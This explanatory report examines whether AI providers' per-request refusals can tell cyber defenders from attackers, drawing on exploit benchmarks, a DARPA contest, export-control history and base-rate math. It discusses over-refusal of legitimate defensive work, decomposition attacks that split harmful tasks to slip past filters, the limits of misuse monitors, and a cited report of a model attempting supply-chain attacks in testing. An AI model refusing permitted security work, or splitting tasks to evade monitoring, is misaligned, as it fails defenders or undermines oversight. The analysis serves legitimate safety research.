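# Can refusing individual requests separate cyber defenders from attackers?

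## The question: refusals, defenders and attackers

Companies that sell access to large language models try to stop people from using the models to break into computers. One of their main tools is refusal, in which the model, or a filter the company has placed around it, turns down a request that looks like part of an attack. Refusals can also block the people who protect software, because they have to find its flaws too and may ask for help in the same words as attackers.

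A user might paste in part of a photo-viewing program and write, "I suspect this code has a flaw in how it handles long captions. Can you confirm that some input really sets it off?" The sender could be the program's maintainer, who looks after its code and publishes new versions. Somebody has reported the flaw, and the maintainer wants to know whether it is real before changing anything. The sender could equally be an intruder who wants to get into the computers of people who use the program, and who doesn't want to waste time on a flaw that can't be triggered. If the program's code is public, both can see the same lines and send exactly the same message. Fortune (2026) described a similar hypothetical case in its coverage of Astra, a model from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In that case, someone asks for help to find and patch a flaw, and the model mistakes the request for an attempted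 attack and refuses.

### Flaws, proofs and exploits

Suppose the photo viewer sets aside a fixed amount of memory for a picture's caption and never checks how long the caption is. That missing check is a vulnerability. *Vulnerability*, an entry by CERT/CC, a US centre that handles reports of software flaws, defines the word as any conditions or behaviours that let someone break a security policy, whether or not the policy is written down. Here the unwritten policy is that opening a picture should only display it.

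A proof of concept is an input or small program that shows that someone can trigger the flaw but is not ready for use in an attack. One example is a picture with a caption so long that the viewer crashes. An exploit is code or input that uses the flaw to gain an effect the system's owner did not allow, such as a picture that makes the viewer run the intruder's own commands. One of the official definitions of *vulnerability* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes the two actions by referring to a weakness that someone may "intentionally exploit or accidentally trigger". The sender of the message about captions asks only about triggering the flaw. Still, a proof of concept can help an attacker, and CERT/CC advises people who publish a flaw on their own to explain it well enough for users to protect themselves but to leave out a full proof of concept.

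A patch is the repair. NIST's *Update* lists it among the modifications to code that correct security or functionality problems. For the photo viewer, it might be a line or two that checks the caption's length. The maintainer can reuse the proof of concept to test the patch by opening the same picture in the repaired program. If the viewer still crashes, the patch has failed.

An AI agent is a model connected to tools that let it read files, run commands, look at the results and choose its next step. *Navigating Dual-Use*, an essay on refusal policy by the AI security company Irregular, describes chatbots as responding to prompts and agents as handling tasks. Given the message about captions, a chatbot would write out a test for the user to run. An agent could build the photo viewer, make the picture, open it, record the crash and report back. One sentence from the user then sets off a long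 series of actions, and the company has to decide whether to apply its rule to the sentence, the actions, or both.

Messages like this one are dual-use requests because the answer would help both a defender and an attacker. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* defines a dual-use question slightly differently, as one with unclear intent. The difference matters because a user can make the intent sound clear without making the answer any less useful to an attacker.

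### Where refusals come from, and what else can happen

Developers can train a model to refuse requests itself. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI previously trained its models to answer safe requests in full and decline unsafe ones, relying on the intent implied by the wording to tell them apart. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the training reward to a safety score between 0 and 1 multiplied by a helpfulness score. In a hypothetical case, a complete answer that scores 0.1 for safety and 1 for helpfulness earns 0.1, while a more general answer that scores 1 for safety and 0.6 for helpfulness earns 0.6. The model therefore learns to give the useful general answer and leave out the dangerous detail. If no part of the request is safe to answer, it learns to decline and suggest an alternative.

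Refusals can also come from a filter, typically a classifier, which is a separate AI system that checks the traffic and stops whatever it rates as dangerous. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, runs classifiers alongside its models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals, classifiers around the model and later detection of abuse as separate layers. When a filter blocks a request, the user may wait longer than usual and then receive nothing. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a notice that such a check is running does not by itself mean that the user has broken any rule. A filter can also redirect a request instead of blocking it. When a classifier caught a cybersecurity request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic had an older model that was much weaker at hacking answer instead.

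Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Same Request, Different Boundary*, sort responses into four outcomes. In a refusal, the model declines to help. Bounded assistance is a useful answer that withholds the operational part of the request. For the photo viewer, the model might explain why the missing length check is dangerous, and even write the patch, without producing a picture that causes the crash. Full help would include the picture. In a provider block, the company's filter prevents the model from returning its own answer.

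A refusal and a provider block are equally disruptive to a maintainer with a release due, but Yang and colleagues count them separately to see which layer stopped the request. The distinction also matters to the company, which can loosen a filter by changing a threshold but may have to retrain an overcautious model. Bounded assistance is harder to score because it gives real help to a maintainer who mainly wanted the patch, but very little to one who wanted to know whether the flaw was real. A study that counts every bounded answer as "helped", or every one as "refused", will misdescribe one of these cases.

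### What a decision can rest on

A company that has to decide about the message on captions could draw on five kinds of information.

- The request: the words the user has just sent, with whatever code came attached. A request-level refusal policy is a rule that decides whether to help from this text alone.
- The conversation: earlier messages in the same session. The user may have pasted in the original bug report, or may have asked which hospitals run the photo viewer.
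- The whole workflow: what the user or the agent does before and after, across sessions. A patch may follow the crash, or an attempt to reach other people's machines. Only at this level does a decomposition attack become visible, in which the attacker divides a harmful task into requests that each look harmless.
- The target system: a test copy on the maintainer's own computer, or a live machine that belongs to someone else.
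- The user's identity: who is asking, and who authorised the work. Under trusted access, the company checks this beforehand and relaxes its refusals for those who pass.

The text of a request can provide a good deal of evidence about its risk. Irregular points out that a request to apply non-standard encryption across large parts of a file system suggests ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files for money, more than a concern for privacy. In Irregular's view, difficulty also matters, because expert techniques are harder to find elsewhere and fewer people have a use for them. Timing matters too, since a request to exploit a flaw that became public yesterday, when few people have installed the patch, is riskier than the same request about a flaw from years ago.

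An intruder can type "I maintain this program" as easily as the real maintainer can. *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, says that Claude typically cannot verify what people claim about themselves or their intentions. It still gives such claims some weight, because an unverified reason can make an innocent reading more or less likely, and a user who lies to get help takes on part of the blame for what follows. But a request-level policy has no means of checking whether the claim is true.

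Companies already use more than the text of a request. OpenAI has Astra refuse a broader range of requests from accounts that it considers higher risk. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the rules for developers who build on its models, a customer can temporarily lose access when suspicious activity across its traffic passes a threshold. For customers whose data OpenAI does not retain, it also blocks individual requests, presumably because it has less of a record to review. The practical advantages of a request-level policy are that it needs no stored history, identity documents or information about the target, and that it can act before any harm is done. The question is whether the request alone is enough to separate defenders from attackers, or whether the other four kinds of information are also needed.

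### Two meanings of "separate"

A refusal rule might separate users, so that the maintainer gets help and the intruder doesn't. Or it might separate kinds of help, allowing fixes for known flaws and ruling out ransomware without determining who is asking. A rule can separate kinds of help very well without separating users at all, and much of the confusion about refusals comes from mistaking success at one for success at the other.

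Anthropic's rules for Claude Fable 5, a model it has since updated, divided cybersecurity work into four categories. At one end were prohibited uses, such as developing ransomware and other malicious software. Anthropic acknowledged that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as ways of evading detection, but it prohibited them because attackers gain much more from them. At the other end were benign uses, such as debugging, reading logs and fixing known flaws. The user's identity made no difference in either of these categories.

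The dual-use categories in between were harder to handle. High-risk dual use included exploit development and penetration testing, in which an organisation has its own systems attacked to find weak points. Security professionals do this work every day. Anthropic wrote that context distinguishes legitimate work from harmful work: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" A classifier reading prompts could not reliably determine this, so Anthropic chose to block the whole category, including requests from honest penetration testers, until it had better ways to limit access to people it knew to be acting in good faith. It was therefore separating kinds of help rather than users. The remaining category, low-risk dual use, covered tasks that lean towards defence, such as finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. Anthropic expected to allow many of these requests while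 still blocking a large fraction.

The message about captions falls close to one of these borders, which change over time. With the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic began to allow the discovery of vulnerabilities in source code, but not necessarily their confirmation. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, leaves code review and the patching of known issues open to everyone, but lists "validating exploits" as an example of work that Claude may block and that may require a user to apply for verified access.

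*Claude's Constitution* describes a way to decide what help to give without knowing who is asking. Claude imagines that 1,000 different users have sent the same message and looks for the best single response to all of them, without sorting the senders by intent. On this view, Claude's answers are "more like policies than individual choices". Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to hurt people. Claude can help with other tasks even if most senders mean harm, because the possible harm is small or the remaining users benefit a lot.

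Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* argues for judging a request by its technical content and ignoring the user's stated purpose. It gives the example of two prompts that ask for identical actions and differ only in stated intent. A rule that helps with one and refuses the other separates users only by the purpose they state, and attackers can lie about theirs. Irregular acknowledges that its own approach also has a gap, since judging each prompt in isolation can miss a task that someone has split across several prompts.

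### Two errors

A rule can go wrong by refusing a defender or by helping an attacker. Refusing a request made for a legitimate purpose, called a false refusal, can leave a maintainer with an unconfirmed flaw and an untested patch, which is why Anthropic tells Claude never to treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe. Helping an attacker can result in a working break-in. Irregular holds that any policy will lead to both errors, and that companies should weigh them openly against each other.

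Anthropic's classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, a band the company calls a safety margin. Widening the margin stops more attackers but also more defenders. Anthropic made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, so a request had to look very clearly safe to get through. OpenAI made a similar choice with Astra and warned that its extra checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security.

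For the same reason, a study that measures only one of the errors also cannot settle the question. A model could get a perfect score for never helping attackers by refusing every request, or for never refusing defenders by answering every request. If a model refuses nine in ten attackers but also nine in ten defenders, its refusals don't separate the two groups. To show that a rule separates users, a study has to find a gap between the two refusal rates for the same model under the same settings. The requests also have to be comparable. If the attackers in the test ask for ransomware and the defenders ask for help with log files, a gap shows only that the rule separates kinds of help.

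Yang and colleagues record full help when the model hands over the capability the user asked for. They did not run the answers against live systems, so a record of full help does not show whether the answer would have let an attacker break in.

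## How far defensive work and exploit development share the same steps

At first, neither the photo viewer's maintainer nor the intruder knows that the caption code lacks a length check. Both have to find the mistake, make a picture that triggers it and work out how much damage it could do, and their work differs only after that.

| Maintainer | Intruder | How alike |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the flaw by reading the code or feeding the program malformed files | Finds it in the same ways | The same |
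| Makes a picture that crashes the viewer | Makes the same picture | The same |
| Judges the severity, to decide how soon to fix the flaw | Judges the severity, to decide whether to go on | Similar |
| Writes a patch | Makes the exploit reliable on other people's computers | Different |
| Retests with the picture and variations on it | Chooses targets that still run the faulty version | Mostly different |
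| Discloses the flaw and publishes the patch | Keeps quiet and delivers the picture | Opposite |
| Gets users to install the patch | Keeps access to the victims' computers | Different |

The steps in the maintainer's column form a find–fix–verify loop. After patching the flaw, the maintainer returns to the crash to test the repair, and a careful maintainer will try to bypass the patch much as an intruder would. The table would look different for a penetration tester, who carries out many of the steps in the intruder's column.

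The later stages of an attack, though, are not part of a maintainer's work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests them separately from flaw-finding, on simulated networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with strong security controls and no planted way in. With their safeguards off, both Astra models broke into it in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Someone who wants to confirm a bug in a caption reader doesn't need this skill. A request for help moving through a company's network is therefore much better evidence about the sender than a request for help crashing a program.

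### Does a defender need a working trigger?

Companies with bug-bounty programmes pay outsiders to report flaws, and they expect to be able to reproduce those flaws. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a report as containing a title, details of the flaw and the steps to reproduce it. The company's staff then follow those steps. This takes a lot of manual work because many reports are unclear or incomplete, and the correspondence can go on for months.

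One example is a flaw in Lunary, a platform for AI developers. One customer could delete another customer's project because the code never checked who owned it. To confirm the report, someone had to log in as one customer and delete another's project. Triggering a flaw like this is the same act as exploiting it, whereas an image that crashes a program is still some way from a break-in. A rule that allows proofs of concept but forbids exploits therefore can't separate the two for flaws like Lunary's.

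Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, told TechCrunch in July 2026 that it is hard to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to use it, according to Antipov's *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (2026). Attackers may have no way to reach the faulty code, or the flaw may appear only in a rare configuration. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) gives the same argument with "reproduce" in place of "use". The difference matters because reproducing a flaw may take only a proof of concept, while using it takes at least part of an exploit. In both versions, Anley is talking about how dangerous a flaw is, which is harder to establish than whether it exists.

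Some evidence comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gives partners its strongest models to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports some of the flaws it finds itself in open-source programs. It sends many of these findings to six outside security firms, which reproduce each one before writing a report (Anthropic, 2026). By November 2026 the firms had confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they had reviewed, or 94.2%. Maintainers can also ask for findings that nobody has checked. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic and went through 34 of them. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the flaw-tracking company VulnCheck, reports that 19 of the 34 were not vulnerabilities, six were real but of low severity, and nine still awaited a verdict. VulnCheck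 blames Anthropic's new scanning service for shifting the checking onto maintainers.

Those two results differ partly because of how flaws are counted. The security firms count a flaw as valid even if somebody else has already reported it or the maintainer will never fix it, and curl is a single project that many people have already combed through. Still, unreproduced reports take up maintainers' time. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, calls a report without a reproducible proof of concept a candidate rather than a vulnerability. Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI search that cross-checks each finding and attaches evidence before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 findings it has reported.

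But plenty of defensive work needs no triggering input. Anyone who reads the photo viewer's code can see that it copies a caption without checking the length, and adding the check takes less effort than building a picture that crashes the program. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI agents write exploits, takes some of its flaws from public records of bugs that people found by code audit or similar means. Those records contained no triggering input, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 make one for each. The people who found the bugs may have had triggers they never published, but the bugs were publicly recorded without them.

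Hardening is another example. Operating systems and browsers have general protections that make a whole class of flaws difficult to exploit without repairing them, for instance by shuffling where a program keeps things in memory. Whoever switches these protections on doesn't need to know about any particular flaw. Wang and colleagues first ran their test with the protections off, then repeated the successful attacks with them on. Successes fell from 157 to 45 for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking skills, and from 120 to 21 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

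A defender can often repair a flaw without triggering it, but without a trigger it is much harder to prove to a busy maintainer that the flaw is real or to check that the patch works. Judging severity may take more than a trigger. In one of Wang and colleagues' cases, the known trigger crashed only a debugging build of Chrome's JavaScript engine and produced a harmless error in the ordinary build. GPT-5.4 used the same flaw to take control of the program with the standard protections off, but failed once they were back on. A maintainer who saw only the trigger could reasonably have given the flaw too low a priority, while one who saw only the exploit working without those protections would have overrated it.

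### The AI Cyber Challenge

The best-documented attempt to automate the whole defensive process is the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that had to find and patch flaws in real open-source software without human help. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the code of all seven finalists, the organisers' database and the rules. The final lasted about 143 hours and had 63 scored flaws, most of which the organisers had written and planted in the software.

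*Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) recounts that in DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, teams patched their own copies of programs and sent exploit code to prove that their opponents' copies had flaws. In DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge, a team could submit a "proof of vulnerability", the contest's name for a proof of concept, without having to take control of a program.

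A proof of vulnerability earned one or two points, depending on speed, and a working patch earned three to six. Teams could also score by judging whether an automated warning about the code was valid, and by correctly linking the evidence about one flaw. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's account, gives the formula:

Challenge score = accuracy multiplier × (discovery + repair + warnings + linking)

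The multiplier reduced a system's score slightly at first as its accuracy fell, then more steeply. A system that was right half the time lost 6% of its score, and one that was right 40% of the time lost 13%.

In the semifinal, a patch could score only if the same team had also submitted a proof of vulnerability. The organisers dropped this condition for the final because it held back systems that were good at repair but poor at discovery. They still relied on proofs of vulnerability to check patches, testing each patch against those that all the teams had found.

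Three of the seven teams used this freedom to have their systems write patches for suspected flaws that they had not managed to trigger. This made sense for flaws that are obvious in the code but hard to reach by running it. All three teams limited the number of such patches and held them back to reduce the penalties for faulty ones, in one case until thirty minutes before the deadline. Two of the three, Theori and Fuzzing Brain, finished with patch accuracies of 31.7% and 23.3%, against 83.8% for the winner, Team Atlanta. Zhang, Park and colleagues attribute the low figures to bursts of invalid submissions on one or two challenges, probably from poor handling of duplicates, rather than to the missing triggers.

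The best example of repairing flaws without proof that they could be triggered came from shadowsocks, a network tool with five flaws of the same kind in one long function. Three teams patched some of these flaws without having triggers for them, although two of those teams used systems that normally needed a trigger to begin a patch. Some of the systems had recognised the pattern from one example and repaired every instance together.

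The contest also gives a rough measure of how well a system can tell a real flaw from a false alarm without running any code. The organisers sent out 13 automated warnings, five of them false. One system that relied mainly on a model's judgement got ten right, and another got nine. Systems that required a matching crash made fewer mistakes in some cases, but they could never declare a warning false, because the lack of a crash may only mean that nobody has found the right input. Thirteen warnings are too few to rank the methods, though the results suggest that judging from code alone is useful but fairly often wrong.

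A bad patch can also pass a crash test. Zhang, Park and colleagues gave the known triggers to two ordinary patching agents, one of them Anthropic's Claude Code, and had security experts read the patches that passed every automatic check. The experts rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 patches and 26 of the other agent's 57. Some of the rejected patches suppressed the crash but left its cause in place. Others blocked only one route to the flaw, or changed what the program did in ways that the tests didn't cover. Even the best systems in the contest got about a fifth of their patches wrong. The more accurate systems all did extra checking, such as testing against several triggers or running the patched program on many new malformed inputs. Stopping one crash is weak evidence that a repair holds, so part of checking a repair is attacking the repaired program harder, and a request for help with that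 looks even more like an attacker's.

The finalists also found 25 flaws that nobody had planted, in ten open-source projects, and patched 12 of them. It is hard to say how better triggers would have affected the other 13. There is little to compare against, because most research on automatic patching gives the system a trigger at the start, as *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) does with the contest's Java flaws.

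### Whether skill at one stage brings skill at the next

Researchers have built tests that separate finding, triggering, exploiting and repairing a flaw, though less cleanly than the tests' labels imply. If all four tasks took a single skill, a company could hardly offer one without the others.

BountyBench sets three tasks for each of 40 real flaws that companies had paid bounties for. In Detect, the agent has to find a flaw in a program. In Exploit, it has to use a flaw that is described to it. In Patch, it has to repair the code. But even in Detect, an agent passes only by producing an exploit that works on the faulty version and fails on the repaired one, because Zhang, Ji and colleagues had no other general way to check that it had found a real flaw. They grade a patch by running an exploit against it and confirming that the rest of the program still works. They also compare the Exploit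 task to validating an incoming bug report, which companies do routinely as part of defense.

In 2025 the best scores were 12.5% on Detect, 67.5% on Exploit and 90% on Patch. OpenAI's Codex, running the o4-mini model, patched 90% of the flaws but exploited 32.5%. The best Exploit score came from an agent that the researchers had built around Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At least for those models, being good at patching flaws evidently didn't mean being equally good at exploiting them.

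CyberGym tests the step from knowing about a flaw to triggering it. The best models scored under 20% at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The skill seems to carry over to finding unknown flaws. When the CyberGym team ran two older OpenAI models on 431 open-source projects, GPT-4.1 found 7 new flaws and the stronger GPT-5 found 22.

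CyberGym tests whether agents can trigger a flaw, and ExploitGym tests whether they can turn a trigger into an exploit. In ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues gave each agent a trigger for one of 898 real flaws and two hours to develop an exploit that ran unauthorised code. Comparing results on the two tests gives the clearest evidence on whether skill at the first task carries over to the second. LLM Stats (2026) lists CyberGym scores of 83.1% for Mythos Preview, 81.8% for GPT-5.5 and 68.7% for GLM-5.1, a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the provider's safeguards. On ExploitGym the same models succeeded 157, 120 and 4 times respectively. GLM-5.1 was fairly good at writing triggers but could rarely develop them into exploits. It refused 23 of the tasks, far too few to explain the difference. Some of the 898 flaws may be impossible to exploit, so the highest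 achievable score is unknown.

More recent models show a similar gap. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 had improved at identifying flaws but remained substantially behind Claude Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that scores were close to the maximum on the tests first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5, which hid a large difference in exploit development. For the strongest models, the exploit stage is no longer much of an obstacle. Gooding (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra had reached 100% on ExploitBench, a separate test of exploit writing, by September 2026. This weakens the case for a compromise in which a model provides triggers to everyone but withholds exploits, because an attacker with a second model that can write the exploit needs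 only the trigger. For now, an attacker limited to a model like GLM-5.1 would still be unable to turn the trigger into an exploit.

Models' ability to repair flaws has not kept pace with their ability to exploit them. When the software security company Endor Labs tested Claude Fable 5 on fixing flaws in real code, the model scored 59.8% for keeping the program working and only 19.0% for security, despite strong results on offensive tests. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 six severe, complicated flaws and found that few of the patches blocked every known way to exploit the flaw without changing what the program did. These results are hard to reconcile with the 90% on BountyBench. The most likely explanation is the scoring, since a BountyBench patch has to stop only one known exploit, while Mierczuk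 and colleagues required a patch to stop all of them. They also chose hard cases.

ExploitGym also shows that an agent can combine stages that a test keeps separate. GPT-5.5 ran unauthorised code in 210 tasks, but in 90 of them it used a different flaw from the one it was given. Usually it had found a more powerful flaw nearby. Some agents abandoned the assigned flaw as unworkable and searched for new ones. A user who asks an agent about one known bug may therefore receive several unknown ones, and no one could have predicted this from the request.

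The researchers had special permission to run most of these tests without the companies' filters. When they switched OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any exploit, and in 88.2% of tasks the provider blocked the agent before it had used any tools. Exploit development is apparently easy for filters to detect. But Wang and colleagues also list its defensive uses, such as ranking flaws by severity and checking that protections work, and a defender who sent the same task would have been blocked too.

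### Patches as information, and the backlog

A patch helps attackers as well as users, because the changed lines show where the flaw was while everyone who hasn't installed the patch is still exposed. Wang and colleagues treat a patch as information about the cause of a flaw, and in their test they withheld patches from the agents by default to keep the conditions realistic. For some browser flaws whose original triggers were private, the researchers themselves recovered the triggers from tests that developers had published with the patch. The developers were following good practice by keeping the trigger as a permanent test, so that the flaw can't return unnoticed.

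In the AI Cyber Challenge, knowing which lines of code had changed may have helped the competing systems find flaws. Some challenges gave the systems a whole program, and others pointed them to a recent change. The finalists found 22 flaws that ordinary automated testing missed, and 15 of these were in challenges that pointed to a change. The comparison with security patches is loose, because those changes had introduced or exposed flaws, whereas a patch removes one. But a model that can work out a triggering input from a few changed lines can presumably do so from a security patch too.

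Anthropic's ledger of its open-source findings suggests that defenders cannot fix flaws as fast as they find them. VulnCheck reviewed the ledger and counted 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Poireault's summary in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Between early September and early November, the total number of findings grew by 11,813, to 37,966, while the number marked fixed grew by 15.

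Anthropic's own dashboard shows a higher number of fixes, 629. Cornelißen compared the two figures and found both correct. Anthropic counts every reported flaw for which the maintainer has since released a fix, even if the maintainer never replied, whereas VulnCheck counted only entries marked "fixed". Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ended its review with an advertisement for its own product. Even by Anthropic's count, maintainers have fixed only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them, partly because patches take a long time to write.

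Anthropic says human checking is the slowest step. By October it had over 29,000 candidate flaws and had reviewed about 6,000. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic set roughly this rule: everyone may search for flaws, but confirming them is restricted. Such a rule would tend to lengthen the backlog. An intruder doesn't need to clear a backlog, because one working flaw is enough.

### An earlier attempt to draw the line

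Governments had already tried to separate attack tools from defensive work by describing the technology. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about forty countries on which weapons and dual-use goods need an export licence. In December 2013, its members added controls related to "intrusion software", which they defined roughly as software that evades monitoring or defeats a computer's protections in order to extract data or make a program run outside instructions. The controls covered tools for creating and operating such software, and the technical know-how for developing it. The members were targeting companies that sold spyware to repressive governments, but security researchers objected that a detailed bug report sent to a maintainer abroad might contain the same know-how. The United States sought to renegotiate the controls after its draft rules met fierce opposition in 2015.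 In December 2017, the members exempted know-how shared for vulnerability disclosure or for responding to a cyber incident. They kept a technical definition of intrusion software, but defined disclosure by the recipient and purpose. The information has to go to people responsible for fixing the flaw or coordinating the fix, so that they can resolve it. An explanation of how to exploit the photo viewer could therefore go to its maintainer without a licence, but might need one if it were sent to a spyware company.

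## What a decision about one request can achieve in theory

The Wassenaar exemption depends on who receives the information and why, but a policy of refusing individual requests can use only the text of each request. Probability theory limits how well any such policy can separate attackers from defenders. The limit depends on how differently the two groups write their requests, and it applies to any method, from a simple keyword list to the most capable model.

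### The most that any rule can do

Suppose a company could collect every cybersecurity request that defenders send in a year and work out what share each distinct message makes up. Call this set of shares P, and the matching set for attackers Q. A rule gives each message x a probability r(x) of refusal, which is 1 if the rule always refuses the message and 0 if it always answers. The rule then refuses a share of attackers' requests equal to the sum of Q(x) × r(x) over all messages, and a share of defenders' requests equal to the sum of P(x) × r(x). Subtracting the second from the first gives the gap between the two refusal rates:

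Gap = sum over all messages of [Q(x) − P(x)] × r(x)

Refusing a message widens the gap if the message is more common among attackers, and narrows it if the message is more common among defenders. The widest gap therefore comes from refusing every message that is more common among attackers and answering all the others. This gap equals the sum of the positive differences between Q and P, called the total variation distance. The distance is 0 if both groups send the same messages in the same proportions, and 1 if they have no messages in common.

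The numbers in this table are invented, and the rules discussed below it see only the type of request.

| Type of request | Share of defenders' requests | Share of attackers' requests | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a log or an error message | 40% | 10% | −30 |
| Patch a known flaw | 30% | 10% | −20 |
| Confirm that an input triggers a flaw | 25% | 40% | +15 |
| Write a reliable exploit | 4% | 25% | +21 |
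| Write ransomware | 1% | 15% | +14 |

The positive differences add up to 50 points, so the distance is 0.5. A rule that refuses the last three types reaches this limit, turning away 80% of attackers' requests and 30% of defenders'. A company might prefer to refuse only exploits and ransomware, which would turn away 40% of attackers' requests and 5% of defenders'. To stop 90% of attackers' requests, it would have to refuse patches in addition to the last three types, which would turn away 60% of defenders' requests.

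A rule that reads the whole message may do better, because attackers and defenders may write differently even when they want the same type of help. They might attach different code or ask about flaws of different ages. The distance between the two groups' full messages is at least as large as the distance between their request categories. But if both groups send the message about the photo viewer's captions equally often, that message adds nothing to the distance, however carefully the model reads it.

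The same limit appears in research on detecting AI-written text. In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) state that the catch rate can't exceed the false-alarm rate plus the distance. The best rule compares how likely each group is to have produced the text. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) shows that a detector catching 90% of its targets with 1% false alarms needs a distance of at least 0.89, so the two groups' writing can hardly overlap.

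The second paper also derives an upper limit on the performance of systems that give each text a suspicion score. Researchers often measure such systems by their AUC, which here is the chance that a random attacker's request scores higher than a random defender's. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If the distance is d, the AUC can't exceed 1/2 + d − d²/2, which is 0.68 for a distance of 0.2 and 0.875 for a distance of 0.5.

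### When attackers are rare

The gap between refusal rates does not account for how many attackers there are. Suppose a company receives 1,000,000 cybersecurity requests, 0.1% of them from attackers and the rest from defenders. Its rule refuses 90% of attackers' requests and 5% of defenders'. This is a very good rule by the previous section's standard, since a gap of 85 percentage points requires a distance of at least 0.85.

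| | Requests | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Defenders | 999,000 | 49,950 | 949,050 |

Of the 50,850 refusals, 900 went to attackers, or under 2%. For half of the refusals to go to attackers, the company would have to cut its refusal rate for defenders from 5% to about 0.09%. That would widen the gap between the refusal rates for attackers and defenders by only about five points, from 85 to almost 90, so a study that reports only the gap could miss most of the change defenders would notice.

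Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, described the same problem in systems that watch a computer network for break-ins. The paper's example is a small network that logs 1,000,000 records a day, grouped into 100,000 events, two of them intrusions. A detector that catches both intrusions and raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 100,000 produces about one false alarm a day, so about 66% of its alarms are real. At one false alarm per 1,000 harmless events, it produces about 100 a day, and only 2% of its alarms are real. Axelsson expected staff to start ignoring alarms well before false ones became that common. In the published tests Axelsson reviewed, several detectors had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high for this network, though the best came close to a low enough rate.

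A network's security officer can investigate an alarm before acting on it, whereas a refusal takes effect immediately. But a refusal that is usually wrong can still be worth making. In the example, the company refuses about 55 defenders' requests for every attacker's request it stops. The rule does more good than harm if stopping one attacker's request prevents more than 55 times the harm that one false refusal causes. This is easy to believe for ransomware but much harder for a crash in a photo viewer, particularly if the attacker could get the same answer from another model. Anthropic's exercise of imagining 1,000 users who send the same message also requires weighing numbers against harm.

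Tests of safeguards can hide the problem, because researchers usually include plenty of harmful cases. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) therefore reports how much misuse a monitor catches while flagging fewer than 10% of harmless agent runs, instead of a common accuracy score that changes with the proportion of harmful cases. That makes monitors easier to compare, but flagging 10% of harmless runs would be a lot in practice. If one run in 1,000 were misuse, and a monitor caught all of it while flagging 10% of the harmless runs, only about 1% of the flagged runs would be misuse.

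### What a history adds

A company can combine evidence from several requests by starting with the odds that a user is an attacker and multiplying them by each request's likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely an attacker is to send that request as a defender is. In the example, the starting odds are 1 to 999. 90% of attackers' requests are refused, against 5% of defenders', so one refusal multiplies the odds by 18. The odds are then 18 to 999, a probability of just under 2%.

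Suppose instead that an attacker is only 1.2 times as likely as a defender to send each request in a user's history. One such request raises the probability that the user is an attacker from 0.1% to 0.12%, which is too little to justify a refusal. Thirty independent requests multiply the odds by 1.2 to the power of 30, or about 237, which raises the probability to about 19%. It passes 50% after 38 requests and reaches about 79% after 45. A rule that judged each request separately would have no more reason to refuse the 45th than the first.

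This calculation favors the monitor because it assumes that every request shifts suspicion in the same direction. Suppose a more realistic clue appears in 55% of attackers' requests and 45% of defenders'. Its presence multiplies the odds that the user is an attacker by about 1.22, and its absence multiplies them by about 0.82. In 100 requests, a typical attacker shows the clue 55 times and lacks it 45 times. Most of these cancel out, leaving about a 0.7% probability that the user is an attacker. A typical attacker would have to send roughly 340 requests to reach even odds.

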